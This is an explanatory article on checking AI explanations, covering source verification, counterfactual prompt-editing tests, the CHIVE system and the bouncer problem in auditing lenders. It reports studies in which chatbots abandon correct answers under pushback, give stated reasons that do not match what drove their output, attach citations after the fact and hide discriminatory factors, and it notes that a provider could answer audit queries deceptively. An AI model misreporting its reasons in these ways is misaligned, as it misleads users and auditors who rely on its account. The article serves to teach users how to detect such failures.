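The man's question about his loan is like the one about the three exits. He wants to know whether saving is better than repaying, so he can't verify the advice from an explanation that gives only what he would earn from saving. He needs to compare the interest he would earn after tax with the interest he would avoid by repaying, minus the charge.

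To support the argument, Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either one alone. In the 24 they judged did not allow verification, most explanations showed which features of a case had influenced the system, for example by highlighting words in a review. In 21 of these 24, the person and the system together did not do better than either one alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so when the person saw only the system's recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

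The pattern is striking, but the two researchers themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. They may have called an explanation "verifiable" partly because it had worked. A fairer test would be to predict where explanations will help before the results are known.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation can be verified matters more than whether it is faithful. A person may find an answer by intuition and then write a proof. The proof doesn't describe how the person found the answer, but anyone who can follow it can confirm that the answer is right. A faithful list of the thousands of numerical weights in a model, however, would be useless to a borrower. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn a system's strengths over time, and that auditors and developers have their own uses for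 them.

A lender decides whether to approve a loan by forecasting whether the applicant will repay, and nobody can verify that forecast on the day it is made. Fok and Weld point out that two borrowers with identical applications may receive the same recommendation, and then one repays while the other defaults. A refused applicant may be able to use the list of reasons she is given to work out what to dispute, but she cannot use it to confirm that the refusal was correct.

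*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at LMU Munich that casts some doubt on the theory. The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI system suggested an answer and, for 97 participants, also highlighted the words that had most influenced it. The researchers focused on the 14 biographies for which the suggestion was wrong.

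They measured how hard each biography was by looking at how people classified it without help. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular of the five answers, the difficulty score is:

Difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

If everyone chooses the same profession, the score is 0. If the choices are spread evenly over all five, *a* is 0.2 and the score is 1. A biography scores 0.2 if 84% of people agree on the profession and 0.5 if 60% do. Scores in the experiment ranged from 0.1 to 0.66.

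On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with the wrong suggestion less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights agreed with the wrong suggestion slightly more often. The evidence for this shift is modest. The shift was statistically significant for agreement with the AI system but not for the number of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues warn against generalising from the result, which comes from a single task with a single style of explanation.

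They read the result as support for Fok and Weld, because someone who already has a good idea of the answer can see when the highlighted words point the wrong way, whereas someone who is unsure has nothing to compare them with. That is reasonable, but it changes the theory a little. Fok and Weld class word highlights as explanations that do not allow verification, yet here the highlights helped on some decisions. The reader's own knowledge made verification possible, so the same explanation may be checkable for one person and not for another. Highlights therefore help most when people already have a good idea of the answer, which is when they least need the AI system.

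However, some hard questions have answers that are easy to verify. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the mazes were more complex. A complex maze takes a long time to solve, but a route through it is still easy to check. A biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon takes no longer to read than any other, but it is hard to judge which of the two plausible answers is right. Explanations can help a lot with the first kind of difficulty but very little with the second. Much of the man's problem is arithmetic, so an explanation that shows the working is useful. But no explanation will let him verify an answer about whether he would regret having less cash to hand.

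### How much sources help

A link lets readers check an explanation against an outside source. Kim and colleagues tested the effects of both explanations and links. Each participant answered eight questions, and Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
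|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first row because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

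Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may have helped less than the gap suggests. People also spent about two minutes on a question when they clicked, compared with about one minute when they didn't.

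Opening a source was not enough to check an answer. People who did so were still wrong more often than right on these questions, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant. Several participants also said that links alone made an answer more credible, which is a poor reason to believe it if nobody has read the sources.

An older study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared reading an explanation with reading the source. Eighty people judged deliberately deceptive claims that others had written using facts from Wikipedia. One group saw an explanation by ChatGPT and another saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages. Overall accuracy was 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% for a group that saw neither. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with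 the passages.

When ChatGPT was wrong, people given its explanation answered correctly 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people given the passages and 49% for people with no help. A fourth group, given both the passages and an explanation that cited them, got 43% right. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Today's chatbots are wrong less often than the ChatGPT of 2023, but a lower error rate doesn't change how an error affects a reader. Spending the extra minute and a half on the passages helps protect readers when the explanation is wrong.

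Some readers rightly rejected ChatGPT's verdict without any passages. About 41% of the reasons they gave were that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both for and against a claim, which any user can ask a chatbot to do. When ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, seeing both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56%. When the ordinary explanation was right, seeing both sides lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73%, because ChatGPT could also write a convincing argument for the false side. On these figures, asking for both sides improves accuracy overall only if the chatbot is right less than about 60% of the time, and in the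 experiment it was right 78% of the time. The method may still help when the user has particular reason to doubt the chatbot, but it does not replace reading the source.

### Checking a citation step by step

One of Si and colleagues' claims, about former New York Yankees baseball manager Joe Torre, shows how to check a cited statement. The researchers gave ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia and asked it to explain why the claim was true. ChatGPT replied, crediting Wikipedia, that Torre managed the team from 1996 to 2007 and ranks third in Major League Baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager.

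The reader should first check that the source exists, here by opening Wikipedia's article on Torre. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references, so readers should search for a plausible title that has no link before relying on it. Systems that search the web are less likely to invent sources. When Kim and colleagues collected sources from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, every one was real. A dead link is weaker evidence of invention than a title that no library or search engine can find, because websites move and delete pages.

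The next step is to check whether the source supports the sentence, which often contains several claims. This one gives the years, the number of wins and the rank. The quickest method is to search the article for "2,326" and read the text around it. Si and colleagues confirm that the number of wins is right but that it put Torre fifth, not third. A reader who checked only the years and the wins would have found both correct and might have assumed that the rank was too. The explanation misled some of the participants.

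Sourcing errors were common in the largest recent test of AI assistants' news answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages and assessed the answers. According to The Sofia Globe's *Study*, a news report on the findings, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning that the attribution was missing, misleading or incorrect. Major accuracy errors affected 20%, and 45% had at least one significant problem of some kind.

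The rate varied widely between products. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants was below 25%. It also reported an improvement. A BBC study in February 2025 had found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, compared with 37% in the later study. The later study's overall rate was 45%, so the 37% presumably covers only the BBC's share of the questions.

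The broadcasters who produced these figures were judging how other companies' products use their own journalism, and they want regulators to act, so they are not neutral. The sourcing problems they counted include missing attributions, which a reader can spot at once and which do not mislead in the same way as a false link. The results describe the assistants of 2025, which have changed since, and the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. The figures are a good reason to open the link, but a user cannot infer from them how likely today's answer is to be wrong.

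A source can support a sentence and still be a bad source. ASIS notes that some answers in the EBU study presented opinion or satire as fact. In such a case, the cited page may contain exactly the words the assistant attributed to it, so finding them there doesn't show that the claim is true. An old page may also support a statement that is no longer true. Torre's rank, for example, could fall as other managers win more games, so a reader who needed to be certain would follow the article's references to the league's records. The man with the loan should treat a general web page about repayment charges as background and take the actual charge from his contract.

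Checking a citation gives a reader only limited evidence of whether the model used the source or attached it afterwards. If the article ranks Torre fifth and the answer ranks him third, the model either misread the article or got the rank from somewhere else. If the ranks match, the reader learns much less, because a model that attached the citation afterwards (post-rationalisation) would produce the same sentence and citation. Wallat and colleagues, and Khan and Bhuyan, could measure whether models used their sources only because they ran the systems themselves under controlled conditions.

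The Torre case shows how loosely an answer can be connected to the source it cites. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue that the claim was false, it ranked him fifth, again crediting Wikipedia. ChatGPT had the same passages both times, and the change in the request changed the rank. A user who saw only one answer would have had no sign of this, though asking again in a different way might have revealed it.

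Kim and colleagues' experiment contains an even clearer case. ChatGPT supplied the text of Theta's answers but no sources, so the researchers sent the same prompts to Perplexity, picked three of its links at random for each answer and added them to the finished text. The links were real and relevant, and participants could check the answers against them. But the links had played no part in producing the text, and participants could not have discovered this from the answers or the linked pages.

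## Changing one detail and asking again

Sources reveal little about what produced an answer. A user can learn more from a counterfactual test, which involves changing one detail of the input, running the system again and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The test requires no access to the system's inner workings, and with a chatbot it takes perhaps 15 minutes.

### How to run the test

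Suppose repaying the loan now would save the man €400 more in interest than he could earn from savings, but the early repayment charge is €600. He gives the chatbot these figures, and it recommends savings and gives the charge as the reason. He can test that explanation in five steps.

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction. If the charge is the reason, the chatbot should recommend repaying when there is no charge. He should write this down before he sees any new answers, and decide what counts as recommending savings, so that he doesn't read a vague reply as the result he expects.
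2. Change only the factor that the explanation names. He copies his original message, replaces "a charge of €600" with "no charge" and leaves every other word alone.
3. Start a new conversation for every run, so that the chatbot cannot see its earlier advice.
4. Run both versions several times, alternating between them. The original needs repeating too, because the first answer may have been an unusual one.
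5. Compare how often the chatbot recommends savings in each version.

If the advice changes as predicted, he can try a more demanding test. The charge outweighs the benefit of repaying only if it is more than €400, so the chatbot should recommend savings when the charge is €500 and repayment when it is €300. A chatbot that recommends savings whenever there is a charge would pass the first test but fail this one.

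### How many runs are enough

A chatbot's advice can vary from run to run, so the man needs to know whether chance could explain the difference in advice between his two versions. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one he saw if the edit made no difference.

Suppose he runs each version three times. The chatbot recommends savings in all three runs with the charge and in none without it. If the charge made no difference, those three recommendations were equally likely to fall in any three of the six runs. There are 20 ways to pick three runs out of six, and only two of them put all three recommendations in the same version, so the p-value is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. With five runs of each version, there are 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten, and the p-value for a perfect split is 2 ÷ 252, or about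 0.008.

| Runs of each version | Savings recommended, with charge | Savings recommended, without charge | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.18 |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Three runs of each version are too few to reach that threshold, whatever the answers. Five runs of each can reach it if there is no more than one stray answer. Five of each is therefore a sensible minimum, and a user who gets a mixed result should run more.

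Showing that a factor doesn't matter takes more runs, because five runs can rule out a large effect but not a small one. Suppose that removing the charge lowers the chance of a savings recommendation from 100% to 80%. Five runs without the charge would still all recommend savings about a third of the time, and the man would see no change. If removing the charge lowered the chance to 50%, he would miss the effect only about 3% of the time.

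The p-values are also valid only if he planned a single comparison. If he tries a dozen edits and remembers only the one that worked, he is more likely to be misled by a split that arose by chance. He can guard against this by repeating that edit with new runs.

### An automated version of the test

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that runs counterfactual tests automatically. One of its investigations looked at a mistake that Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, made when explaining a short animation program. The program's randomNum function produces a random number from two inputs named "max" and "min".

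Those names are misleading. The function takes a random fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9, as if "max" were the upper limit. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs.

If the names caused the mistake, neutral names should prevent it. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in only 1 of 30 runs. CHIVE also tried other edits, some to test rival explanations.

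| Change to the prompt | Share of runs with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both inputs renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Inputs renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what "max" and "min" do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The surrounding program wasn't the cause, because the mistake was just as common without it. Gemma might also have recognised the bad names but not mentioned them, to avoid criticising the user's code. That could not be the whole explanation, because Gemma still made the mistake in 43% of runs when asked to look for bugs. Names that suggest limits produced more mistakes than neutral names, which fits the original explanation well.

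CHIVE finds cases like this in four stages. It first runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies, picks out surprising behaviour in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes/no question for recognising it. That question stays the same for the rest of the investigation. An agent then proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the conclusion.

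A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in Claude fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study, which the researchers did on their own machines. They used 30 runs per edit for the data behind their results and 10 for a cheaper set of training data. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. A user testing one explanation needs far fewer runs than CHIVE, because the explanation already supplies the hypothesis.

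Karvonen and colleagues also examined whether tools for reading a model's internals could help predict the results of these tests. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult one of three tools that translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into words or labelled features. None of the tools helped Claude, which would rank an edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't about 81% of the time, with or without a tool. When Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same task, two of the tools made its predictions worse.

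The tools often detected both the edited detail and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't said which streamer. Gemma chose "xqc", the name of a famous one, which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. When CHIVE changed that setting, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc". Claude predicted this correctly without the tool. With the tool, whose descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, Claude wrongly predicted that the change would make no difference.

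These results cover tools that only read a model's activations, and behaviour whose cause can be found by editing the prompt. Such tools might still be useful for questions that editing the prompt can't answer. But where a user can change the prompt and run it again, the result is more direct evidence than anything these tools provided.

### What can spoil the test

Even careful testers sometimes change more than they intend. Karvonen and colleagues discarded about a tenth of CHIVE's edits because each changed several things at once, and about another tenth because the effect did not recur when an agent made the same kind of edit again. The man could also change more than one thing if he asked about "my other loan, which has no charge", because that loan might have a different interest rate too.

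Some double changes are harder to spot. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt included an expert's opinion and the model had to explain an answer that the expert supported. The researchers then changed the opinion to favour another option but kept the answer the same. The expert now supported a different option and also disagreed with the answer being explained. Either change could have altered the explanation, and the experiment could not separate their effects.

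An AI system's advice can change with the wording of a question as well as its content. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that tests of explanations rarely measure sensitivity to wording separately. The man can check for it by adding a third version that keeps the charge but rephrases something irrelevant, such as "I have a loan" instead of "I've got a loan". If that changes the advice as often as removing the charge does, he can learn little about the charge from his first result.

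Two factors may also work only in combination. When CHIVE renamed "max" but kept "min", Gemma's error rate fell from 87% to 17%. When it renamed "min" but kept "max", the rate fell to 7%. Someone who tried only one of these edits would probably have blamed only the name they changed, although the mistake was common only when both names were present.

The reverse can happen when either of two factors is enough to produce the advice. Suppose the man has no emergency fund, and the chatbot would recommend savings for that reason even without the repayment charge. Removing only the charge would not change the advice, and neither would adding only an emergency fund. The advice would change only if he did both. If a single edit has no effect, he should also change the next most likely reason before dismissing the explanation.

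Some chatbots use details from earlier conversations in new ones, or tailor their answers to a stored profile. If the man's chatbot has stored the fact that his loan has a charge, his edited message will contradict it. He can avoid this by turning off memory and personal instructions, if the chatbot allows it, or by using a temporary chat that ignores them.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much an earlier exchange can distort a result. Models first solved a maths problem, then rewrote it so that the answer would be a particular number, and finally solved the rewritten problem. Llama 3.3 70B gave the target number 13% of the time when it saw only the rewritten problem, but 61% of the time when the earlier exchange was still in the conversation. For Mistral Small, another open-weight model, the figures were 0% and 86%.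 The problems were the same in both conditions, so the earlier exchange must have influenced the answers. On a set of yes/no decisions that included loan approvals, the effect was reversed for the Llama model, which made the target decision 90% of the time without the earlier exchange and 77% with it.

The provider may also change the model during the test. If the man ran all his original messages on Monday and all the edited ones on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like an effect of the charge. Alternating the two versions in one sitting makes this mistake much less likely. He should note the date and the model's name, because the result may not hold for a later model.

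### Asking the chatbot instead

Asking "Are you sure that was the reason?" in the same conversation is quicker, but chatbots often respond to the challenge itself. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that when users replied to correct answers with a bare "Are you sure?", chatbots gave up between 6% and 52% of even the answers they held most firmly, depending on the model. Versions of the same models that had not been trained to be chatbots gave up almost none.

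Challenging a model's answer can also help. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), whether the model gives in or corrects itself depends on how much it is allowed to write before it answers. With space to reason, it can use the challenge as a cue to look for mistakes. But its answer may still contradict its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes conversations in which a model's chain of thought kept reaching the correct option under repeated pushback, while its stated answer changed to a wrong one.

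These studies tested challenges to answers rather than explanations, but the man would face the same difficulty. If the chatbot replies that the real reason was his lack of an emergency fund, he cannot tell whether it has corrected itself or only backed down because he challenged it.

He could instead ask a neutral question, such as "Would your advice change if there were no charge?" Karvonen and colleagues tried this with two models from the Qwen family. Each prompt contained a hint, such as the user's own opinion, and each model had given the answer that the hint suggested. The researchers then asked whether removing the hint would change that answer. They had already established that it would in exactly half the cases. The smaller model answered yes almost every time, and the larger one nearly always answered no. Both were therefore right about half the time, and a user could learn almost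 nothing from their replies. Training on the results of CHIVE's experiments improved both models, but a user can't know whether a chatbot has had such training.

A user can ask for the explanation again in several new conversations, which avoids the pressure of challenging the model's answer. If the reasons differ each time, as Grok's did when users asked about its suspension, they cannot all be complete. If they agree, the user learns only that the explanation is consistent, because a model that guesses at its reasons from the question and the answer may well make the same wrong guess every time.

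CHIVE asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb* and gave the show's popularity as the reason in its chain of thought. This reason was convincing but misleading. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. The show was just as popular in either position, so asking about its popularity again would not have revealed the effect of its position.

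### Asking what would change the answer

A user can also ask the chatbot to suggest the edit. The man might ask what would have to be different for the chatbot to recommend repayment. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It can be useful because it is a definite prediction, but it is often wrong.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions with seven models. In one task, a model read a person's age and education and judged whether their income was above $50,000. The model then had to change those details so that it would give the opposite answer. The researchers ran each model on all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew which changes would reverse its answer and which of those was the smallest.

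When the models could make any change, 97% of their suggestions on the income task worked, but most were much larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's model o3 had to alter a house's details so that o3 itself would judge the price to be above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, it chose the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such a suggestion is valid, but the user learns very little from it about where the model's judgment changes.

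When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the share of valid suggestions on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The models usually changed too little. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

Unstable answers don't explain most of these failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways and ran Llama 3.3 70B on each version. Of the suggestions that had failed originally, 91.4% failed with every wording. They also read 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1 working on the house price task. The model compared possible changes carefully but never tried to predict its own answer, and often wrote as if another model would make the judgment. Telling it to predict its own answer raised the share of valid suggestions only from 21% to 23%.

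A newer study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It asked ten models to edit short texts, including film reviews, just enough to reverse their own judgments. Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits worked about 4% of the time and the largest one's 89%. Across all the tests, success rates were about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size.

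The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model can reverse its verdict on a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", a small edit to the text but a large change in meaning. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original, but not whether a smaller one would have worked. Their results suggest that large models can often identify which details matter, while the 2025 results show that models are poor at judging how much those details must change. Kalyvas and colleagues still advise checking whether such explanations are reliable.

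Explanations in ordinary prose may be even less helpful. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues reported normalized simulatability gains on choices between two options. But when Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain surprising behaviour in open-ended conversations, the explanations did not help other models predict the effects of edits. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the tasks do.

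The man can still ask the chatbot what would change its advice, as long as he treats the reply as a suggestion to test. If it says that a charge below €200 would make repayment better, he can change the charge in his original message to €150 and send it in new conversations. He will then see what the chatbot recommends, so he doesn't have to trust its knowledge of itself.

### What a result shows

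If the advice changes as predicted, the man has good evidence that the charge influences what this chatbot says about his loan. The explanation therefore includes a real factor, though perhaps not the only one or the most important. The test doesn't show how the model used the charge, or whether the advice is sound, since a chatbot may respond to the charge consistently and still get the sum wrong.

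If the advice stays the same in every run, the charge probably didn't decide it on its own. The charge may still have contributed, particularly if he has another good reason to save. The result also doesn't show that anyone lied.

The test works only for factors the user can change. If a bank runs the chatbot and has instructed it to favour savings accounts, the man cannot delete that instruction and ask again. He would have reason to suspect such an instruction if the chatbot kept advising him to save even when there was no charge and he had plenty of cash. He could send the same message to another company's chatbot, but a different answer would not show that the bank's instructions were responsible, because the model would probably be different too.

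The refused loan applicant has even less control, because she cannot submit ten altered applications to the lender and compare the decisions. She would have to find an applicant who forms an incoherent pair with her, matching her in every factor the lender says it uses but receiving a different decision.

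## When a service explains a decision about one person

A loan applicant can't change most of the personal information a lender uses the way a chatbot user can edit a prompt. She may be able to pay off some debts over a year or two, but she can't change her age to see whether the decision changes, and giving false details in a real application can be fraud. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) ask whether someone in her position can tell that a provider is hiding its real reasons. They call this the bouncer problem because they compare the provider to a dishonest club bouncer.

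Their model divides the facts in her record into admitted factors, which the lender says it uses, and hidden factors, which it would rather not explain. Here the admitted factors are her debts, her income and the age of her bank account. Some hidden factors are trade secrets, so hiding a factor doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

Let *a* stand for an applicant's admitted factors, *h* for the hidden ones and *C*(*a*, *h*) for the lender's decision. The lender really does ignore the hidden factors if changing them never changes a decision:

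*C*(*a*, *h*) = *C*(*a*, *h′*) for every *a*, *h* and *h′*

The applicant can check that the reason is true of her and that it fits the refusal, but those checks can't establish this. The equation covers every possible applicant, and she has seen the decision for only one.

### Why one explanation cannot settle the matter

Suppose the lender names only two yes/no factors, whether the applicant has heavy debts and whether her account is new. That gives four kinds of applicant. A rule must approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The applicant has heavy debts and a new account, and the lender refused her. Eight of the 16 rules would refuse her.

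So whatever the lender did, eight rules that ignore her age and sex would have led to the same refusal. Some are silly, such as one that refuses everyone, but others are sensible, and she can't rule out from her own case that the lender used one of those. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that, however many factors the provider admits to using, half of the possible rules based only on those factors would give the same decision.

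Other people's results are of limited help. If she learns the decision for someone with heavy debts and an old account, only four of the eight rules still fit. One result for each of the remaining kinds of applicant would reduce the number to two and then to one, but that last innocent rule would still fit everything she had seen. The number falls to zero only if two applicants of the same kind receive different decisions, which makes them an incoherent pair.

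### Two guests at the club door

Le Merrer and Trédan illustrate this with a club that says it judges guests by whether they are in disguise and what socks they wear, but also uses age. Among guests in disguise, it lets in those under 60 and turns away the rest.

Two men arrive at a club in disguise, both wearing white socks. The bouncer lets in the first, who is 49, and explains that the club allows people in disguise. He turns away the second, who is 62, and explains that the club does not allow people in disguise. Each explanation fits the decision it was given for, so neither man alone could show that anything was wrong. If they compare explanations, they will see that the two contradict each other.

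The two men could show that the club wasn't following only its stated rules, even if the bouncer had explained nothing. They match in everything the club admits to using, but it treated them differently, so no rule based only on disguises and socks could have produced both decisions.

Such a match is harder for the loan applicant to find. Her neighbour's loan disproves the list of reasons she was given, if the list is read strictly. But if the neighbour also earns more, the factors the lender admits to using could still explain both decisions. The two applicants would be an incoherent pair only if they matched on income too.

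Even a true incoherent pair doesn't always reveal which hidden factor mattered. In the club door example, the factor must be age because the two guests differ in nothing else. But two real borrowers with the same debts, income and account history will still differ in many other ways. If neither borrower is the refused applicant, the pair proves that the lender uses a factor it hasn't disclosed, but not that this factor affected her application.

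Failing to find an incoherent pair proves much less than finding one. If a rule uses a hidden factor, the equation must fail somewhere, so at least one such pair exists, but there may be very few among all possible applicants. Twenty yes/no factors produce more than a million kinds of applicant. A tester who compares a thousand pairs and finds nothing has shown that the hidden factors rarely change a decision, not that they never do. Certainty would require trying every possible input, which Le Merrer and Trédan consider impossible in practice for modern systems.

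### How often a pair turns up

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard the search is by training 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers and labels each as a good or bad credit risk. The networks were right about 77% of the time. The researchers treated four features as ones a lender might want to hide: employment, age, whether the customer was a foreigner, and an entry that combines sex and personal status.

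For each network, they set aside 50 customers. They replaced each customer's sensitive details with those of each of the other 49 in turn and left the rest of the profile unchanged, which made 2,450 altered profiles. Whenever the network's decision changed, the original and altered profiles counted as an incoherent pair.

| Details swapped | Decisions that changed (standard deviation) | Pairs needed, as published | Pairs needed for 99% confidence, recalculated |
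|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and status | 0.27% (0.51) | 2,555 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% (1.65) | 368 | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% (1.48) | 490 | 246 |
| Foreigner or not | 2.27% (2.17) | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% (3.13) | 160 | 107 |

The last two columns give the number of pairs a tester must try without success before concluding that the network ignores the hidden details. If each pair has a probability *p* of being incoherent, the chance of missing every time in *n* tries is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For 99% confidence this must fall to 1%, which gives:

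*n* = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 4.25%, *n* is just over 106, so the tester needs 107 pairs for 99% confidence. The paper gives 160. Le Merrer and Trédan's preprint has the same counts, so the journal did not introduce the discrepancy. All five published counts match the formula for 99.9% confidence if the counts for age and employment are reversed. The paper almost certainly has those two the wrong way round, because swapping ages changed fewer decisions than swapping employment and so must take more pairs to rule out. Most likely, the paper contains two errors, the stated confidence level and the order of these counts. Correcting the confidence level reduces the number of pairs by a third, but 107 is still far more than one borrower can submit.

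For this calculation, the tester must also know *p* in advance, which nobody outside the lender does. The standard deviations show how much *p* varied, even among networks trained on the same data. For a network one standard deviation below the average on all four details, *p* would be 1.12%, and the tester would need 409 pairs.

In other respects, the search could be easier than the experiment suggests. The swaps were indiscriminate, so some changed nothing, such as giving a woman the sex and status of another woman with the same status. Someone who suspects age discrimination would compare a 30-year-old with a 65-year-old. In a separate trial, Le Merrer and Trédan picked one of the four features at random and gave it a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100. This changed 8.09% of decisions, and at that rate 55 pairs would be enough. However, the altered profiles were less realistic,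 so a provider might recognise them as fakes. The researchers leave open whether a cleverer search would find pairs more efficiently.

Heavy discrimination is also easier to find than the slight effects in these networks. Le Merrer and Trédan measure it by the disparity ratio, the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the favoured group. A rule of thumb promoted by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Suppose that everyone the lender approves in the disadvantaged group would also have got the loan as a member of the favoured group. If testers compare people who differ only in their group, then:

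Share of incoherent pairs = favoured group's approval rate × (1 − disparity ratio)

If the lender approves half of the favoured group and the ratio is 0.8, 10% of pairs are incoherent, and testing 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the ratio is 0.1, 45% of pairs are incoherent, and eight pairs are enough. Testers who could submit matched cases would therefore easily catch a lender that relies heavily on a hidden factor, but the refused applicant's main difficulty is that she can't submit them.

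### What the argument takes for granted

A lender's explanations for two applications can contradict each other for innocent reasons. The lender may not know why its model made a decision, because its explanation method fits the model badly. It may have replaced the model between the two applications, or a clerk may have mistyped somebody's income. Anyone who finds such a contradiction should rule out these causes before accusing the lender of lying.

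If the lender uses a language model, decisions can also differ by chance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, dealt with this by testing many pairs and comparing the number of changes in each direction. Suppose altering one detail reverses 100 decisions. If chance were responsible, about 50 would go from refusal to approval and about 50 the other way. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

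The test covered seven language models that decided on loans, job applications and university admissions. In 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, the model refused one and treated the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem. It approved the other and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that ratio. It didn't cite religion in either response, so an applicant who read the refusal would have seen only a reasonable objection to their debts. Among all the decisions that changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

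Arcuschin and colleagues could run thousands of pairs because they controlled the applications and could query the models freely. Le Merrer and Trédan's counts also assume unlimited testing, but a real provider can cap requests or ban accounts that send too many. A provider can also answer test cases differently from real ones, which would make a clean result even weaker evidence. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines this risk.

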